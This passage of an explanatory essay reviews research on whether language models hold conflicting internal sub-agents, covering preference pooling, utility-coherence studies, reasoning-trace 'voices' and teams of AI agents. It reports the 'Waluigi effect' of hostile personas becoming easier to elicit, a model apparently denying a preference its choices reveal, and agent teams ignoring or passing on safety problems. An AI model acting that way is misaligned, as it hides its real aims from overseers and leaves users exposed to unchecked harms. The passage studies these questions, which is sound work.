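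Ngo objects to the weighted sum partly because sub-agents can gain by exaggerating their utilities. He therefore expects coalitions to settle on procedures in which honesty pays, and suggests a different one for each task:

- Sub-agents bet on what will happen in a prediction market, where false forecasts lose money.
- They bid in an auction for control of the next actions, because a complex plan needs one sub-agent to control many steps.
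- They vote on values, since no later observation can show that a value was mistaken.

These are proposals for a theory, and Ngo hasn't proved that coalitions would converge on them. The parts could also interfere with each other. A sub-agent that earns money from forecasts and can buy control of actions could profit by causing trouble that only it can predict.

### When every member of a pool can gain

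The model by Lee, Kondor and Ngo is more precise. In Lee and colleagues' framework, a sub-agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model will write. The sub-agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Pooling means combining several distributions into one, and there are two standard ways to do it:

Linear pool: P(o) = Σᵢ βᵢ Pᵢ(o)

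Logarithmic pool: P(o) = (1/Z) Πᵢ Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

Pᵢ(o) is the probability that sub-agent i gives to outcome o, βᵢ is its weight, and Z makes the combined probabilities add up to one. A linear pool is equivalent to picking one sub-agent at random and letting it act. A logarithmic pool multiplies, as Nash's formula does, so it gives a low probability to any outcome that any sub-agent considers nearly impossible.

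An invented example uses Poverty and Animals with equal weights.

| | Poverty's project | Animals' project | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty alone | 19% | 1% | 80% |
| Animals alone | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Linear pool | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool | 5% | 5% | 90% |

Poverty has an average utility of −0.54 when it acts alone. The linear pool lowers this to −0.81 because it makes Animals' project ten times more likely, while the logarithmic pool raises it from −0.54 to −0.51. The figures for Animals are the same, so both sub-agents gain from the logarithmic pool.

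Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make one member better off without making another worse off. A logarithmic pool can benefit every member if there are at least three outcomes, but doesn't always. If each sub-agent gave 49% to its own project, 1% to its rival's and 50% to the shared one, the logarithmic pool would lower each sub-agent's average log probability from −0.74 to −1.12. For some groups, no choice of weights benefits every member.

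Poverty does better in the pool than alone only because on its own it picks outcomes at random, according to its own probabilities. A sub-agent that always picked its favourite outcome when alone could never gain by joining. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting whether the bargainers in earlier sections would want to form a coalition.

Another of the theorems bears on offsetting. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful persona but keeps the model's overall output nearly fixed. Something must cancel the extra push. Either other components that push the same way lose weight, or components that push the opposite way gain it. For example, if the helpful persona gains 0.1, an equally strong hostile one could also gain 0.1 while a neutral component loses 0.2. Lee and colleagues offer this as an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can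 make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. (They also single out a case in which the hostile persona gains and no other component loses weight. That can't happen, because the weights must add up to one.)

They also prove that, within the model, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only strengthening the helpful one, for the same small change in output. They describe all this as a theoretical baseline, so a researcher would still have to run the checks for offsetting described above.

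### Do a model's choices fit one utility function?

The best-known evidence for unity comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model preferred. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², so that the predicted chance of choosing x over y is

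Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the scaled difference into a probability. This formula predicted new choices better in larger models. Cyclic preferences made up less than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes in the largest models. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of them. In open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

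That is strong evidence against random answers but weaker evidence against sub-agents. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would look indifferent. The method therefore hides order effects, which are one of the three signs of sub-agents. Combining the orders is sensible if order effects are only a bias, but it can't show that they are.

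GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly. A hidden sub-agent could explain the mismatch, but so could training that taught the model what to say about equality without changing its answers to other questions.

Later work confirms that a single ranking predicts most simple choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animals, countries and policies) and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Because it fitted each domain separately, it couldn't reveal different rates of exchange between domains. The paper also reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour, which suggests that a stated ranking may not reflect an aim at all.

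Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim more severely. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between the versions on each ladder and 30 unrelated statements, with 20 trials per pair. If a model prefers a moderate version to some statement, it should also prefer a better version to that statement. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the seven-step preference curves rose without a reversal. The models could tell which versions were better, since they chose the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time.

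These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to, because both studies are compatible with a model that mostly follows one ranking but often departs from it slightly. A seven-step curve has six chances to fail, so if each step were independent and went right 91.7% of the time, 59.5% of curves would be perfect. A curve with no reversals also fitted the win rates closely on average.

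Ajayi and colleagues found that performance did not improve steadily with model size. The table gives the share of perfect curves for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without written reasoning before the answer.

| Version, smallest first | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This weakens the claim that larger models are more coherent, though developers often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

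The failures clustered by subject, which is the result most relevant to sub-agents. With reasoning switched on, 89% of curves about life and species were perfect, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise alone would have spread the failures evenly, and suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training texts. However, noise causes more failures when two options are nearly equal, and some subjects may have had closer comparisons. Even if the training texts are the cause, a model can repeat conflicting opinions without containing a part that pursues each one.

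### Different prices for the same thing

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, designed a test that separates noise from lasting inconsistency. They described a customer's tastes to six models and asked them about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They first asked for the most the customer would pay for an item, and second, how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. If a customer would pay at most $250 for one room and $200 for another, and both cost $180, the second answer should be $50.

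Each model answered 300 questions 15 times. Averaging the answers removes random variation, so any remaining mismatch is persistent. Five of the six models failed the test in all nine groups of questions, and the sixth failed in four. Even the best-fitting set of utilities missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons.

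This rules out noise but not sensitivity to wording, because Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of question. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, so the mismatch doesn't show a conflict between the models' own aims. The method would suit a test for sub-agents if testers asked about the model's own choices and used several wordings in each domain. If the exchange rate still depended on the domain under every wording, it would be hard to attribute the difference to phrasing.

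Wording can have a very large effect on a model's choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models, which couldn't communicate, on a vote in which individual and group interests conflicted and an option needed enough support to succeed. Each model saw two logically equivalent descriptions of the vote 20 times each. Support for the same option was 4.3% under one description and 68.8% under the other. If questions in two domains also differ in tone, the wording could produce a gap this large without any sub-agents.

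### Voices in written reasoning

Written reasoning seems to show internal conflict more directly. Kim and colleagues, who found more questions and shifts of perspective in reasoning models, also used a second model as a judge to count the separate voices in each text and describe their personalities. In one chemistry problem, it identified five voices, including a sceptical checker. They tested the judge on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its speaker counts correlated strongly with the actual numbers (0.86), and in debates with two speakers it assigned 82% of the words correctly. But because the debates had several real speakers, the test doesn't show that the judge can recognise one writer who merely sounds like several.

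Kim and colleagues also changed the network directly. They found an internal feature that was active when text expressed surprise in conversation, as "Oh!" does, and strengthened it while a small model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. In another experiment, they trained one model on dialogues and another on single-voice reasoning about the same problems, then rewarded both for correct answers. After 40 steps of reward training, the dialogue-trained model got about 38% right and the other 28%.

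These experiments are good evidence that a conversational style can help a model reason. They don't test whether the voices have different aims, since they all had the same puzzle and the same reward.

Newer tests give reason for caution even about the style. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, stopped two small models from using words such as "wait" and "hmm". Blocking the words raised the larger model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 38.7% to 41.5%. On hard competition mathematics, an instruction to avoid them cut the smaller model's accuracy from 15.1% to 6.7%. The models could still check their work without the words, so counting the words is a poor measure of checking, let alone of conflict. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that "wait" and "but" were among the most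 common markers both before and after a model settled on its answer, so reasoning can still read like an argument after the decision is made.

In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?*, Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) looked for separate voices inside four language models. They extracted a direction of internal activity for each of eight roles, such as planner, explorer and verifier, and tracked these directions as the models reasoned. The eight directions overlapped so much that they amounted to only about two to four independent ones. The directions predicted whether an answer would be correct, but not clearly better than random directions did, so this result is not good evidence for the roles.

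Strengthening or weakening roles at chosen points raised accuracy slightly in three models but cut it from 53.0% to 38.5% in the fourth. Herrmann and colleagues don't claim that the roles are separate agents. Their method could be adapted to test whether roles offset each other, by strengthening one role and measuring whether an opposing role strengthens more than it would after a random change.

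### What teams of AI agents can tell us

Teams of separate AI agents are easier to study than sub-agents inside one system, because researchers know how many agents there are and what each one is supposed to do. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) studied cooperative teams of individually safety-trained agents. On software and consulting tasks, the teams acted less safely than single agents. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism didn't reliably help.

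All of this could have happened even if the agents had the same goals, so a bad joint result isn't evidence that their goals conflict. If two parts of a system both fail to prevent an error, the first thing to check is whether either had the job of preventing it.

Agents that do have different aims could fail in a different way, as Poverty and Animals did over the shared project. This could happen if each user had a separate agent and all the agents drew on one resource.

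The incentives and the arithmetic of voting carry over to sub-agents within one system if they too have separate aims and separate control over a shared resource. Testers could give three agents the A, B and C rankings from the earlier agenda example, try all three voting orders, and see whether the winners match sincere voting or voting that looks ahead. If the agents look ahead, current models can vote strategically when someone assigns them different aims, but this wouldn't show that one model contains sub-agents that vote.

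Other findings depend on the agents being separate. Members of a team send messages, keep their own records and can hide information from one another, whereas parts of one network may share the same information and have no private records or messages. Training also usually adjusts the whole network for one overall reward, while under Nash voting each sub-agent learns from its own reward. Appointing a safety lead works in a team because the agent can read the assignment and act on it, but nobody can give that instruction to a part of a network they haven't identified.

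Teams of agents are probably most useful for checking the tests. Researchers could build one system from several agents with known, conflicting aims and another from a single agent with one aim, then have someone who doesn't know which is which look for the three signs in both. If a method can't tell these two systems apart, its results aren't good evidence that an ordinary language model is divided.
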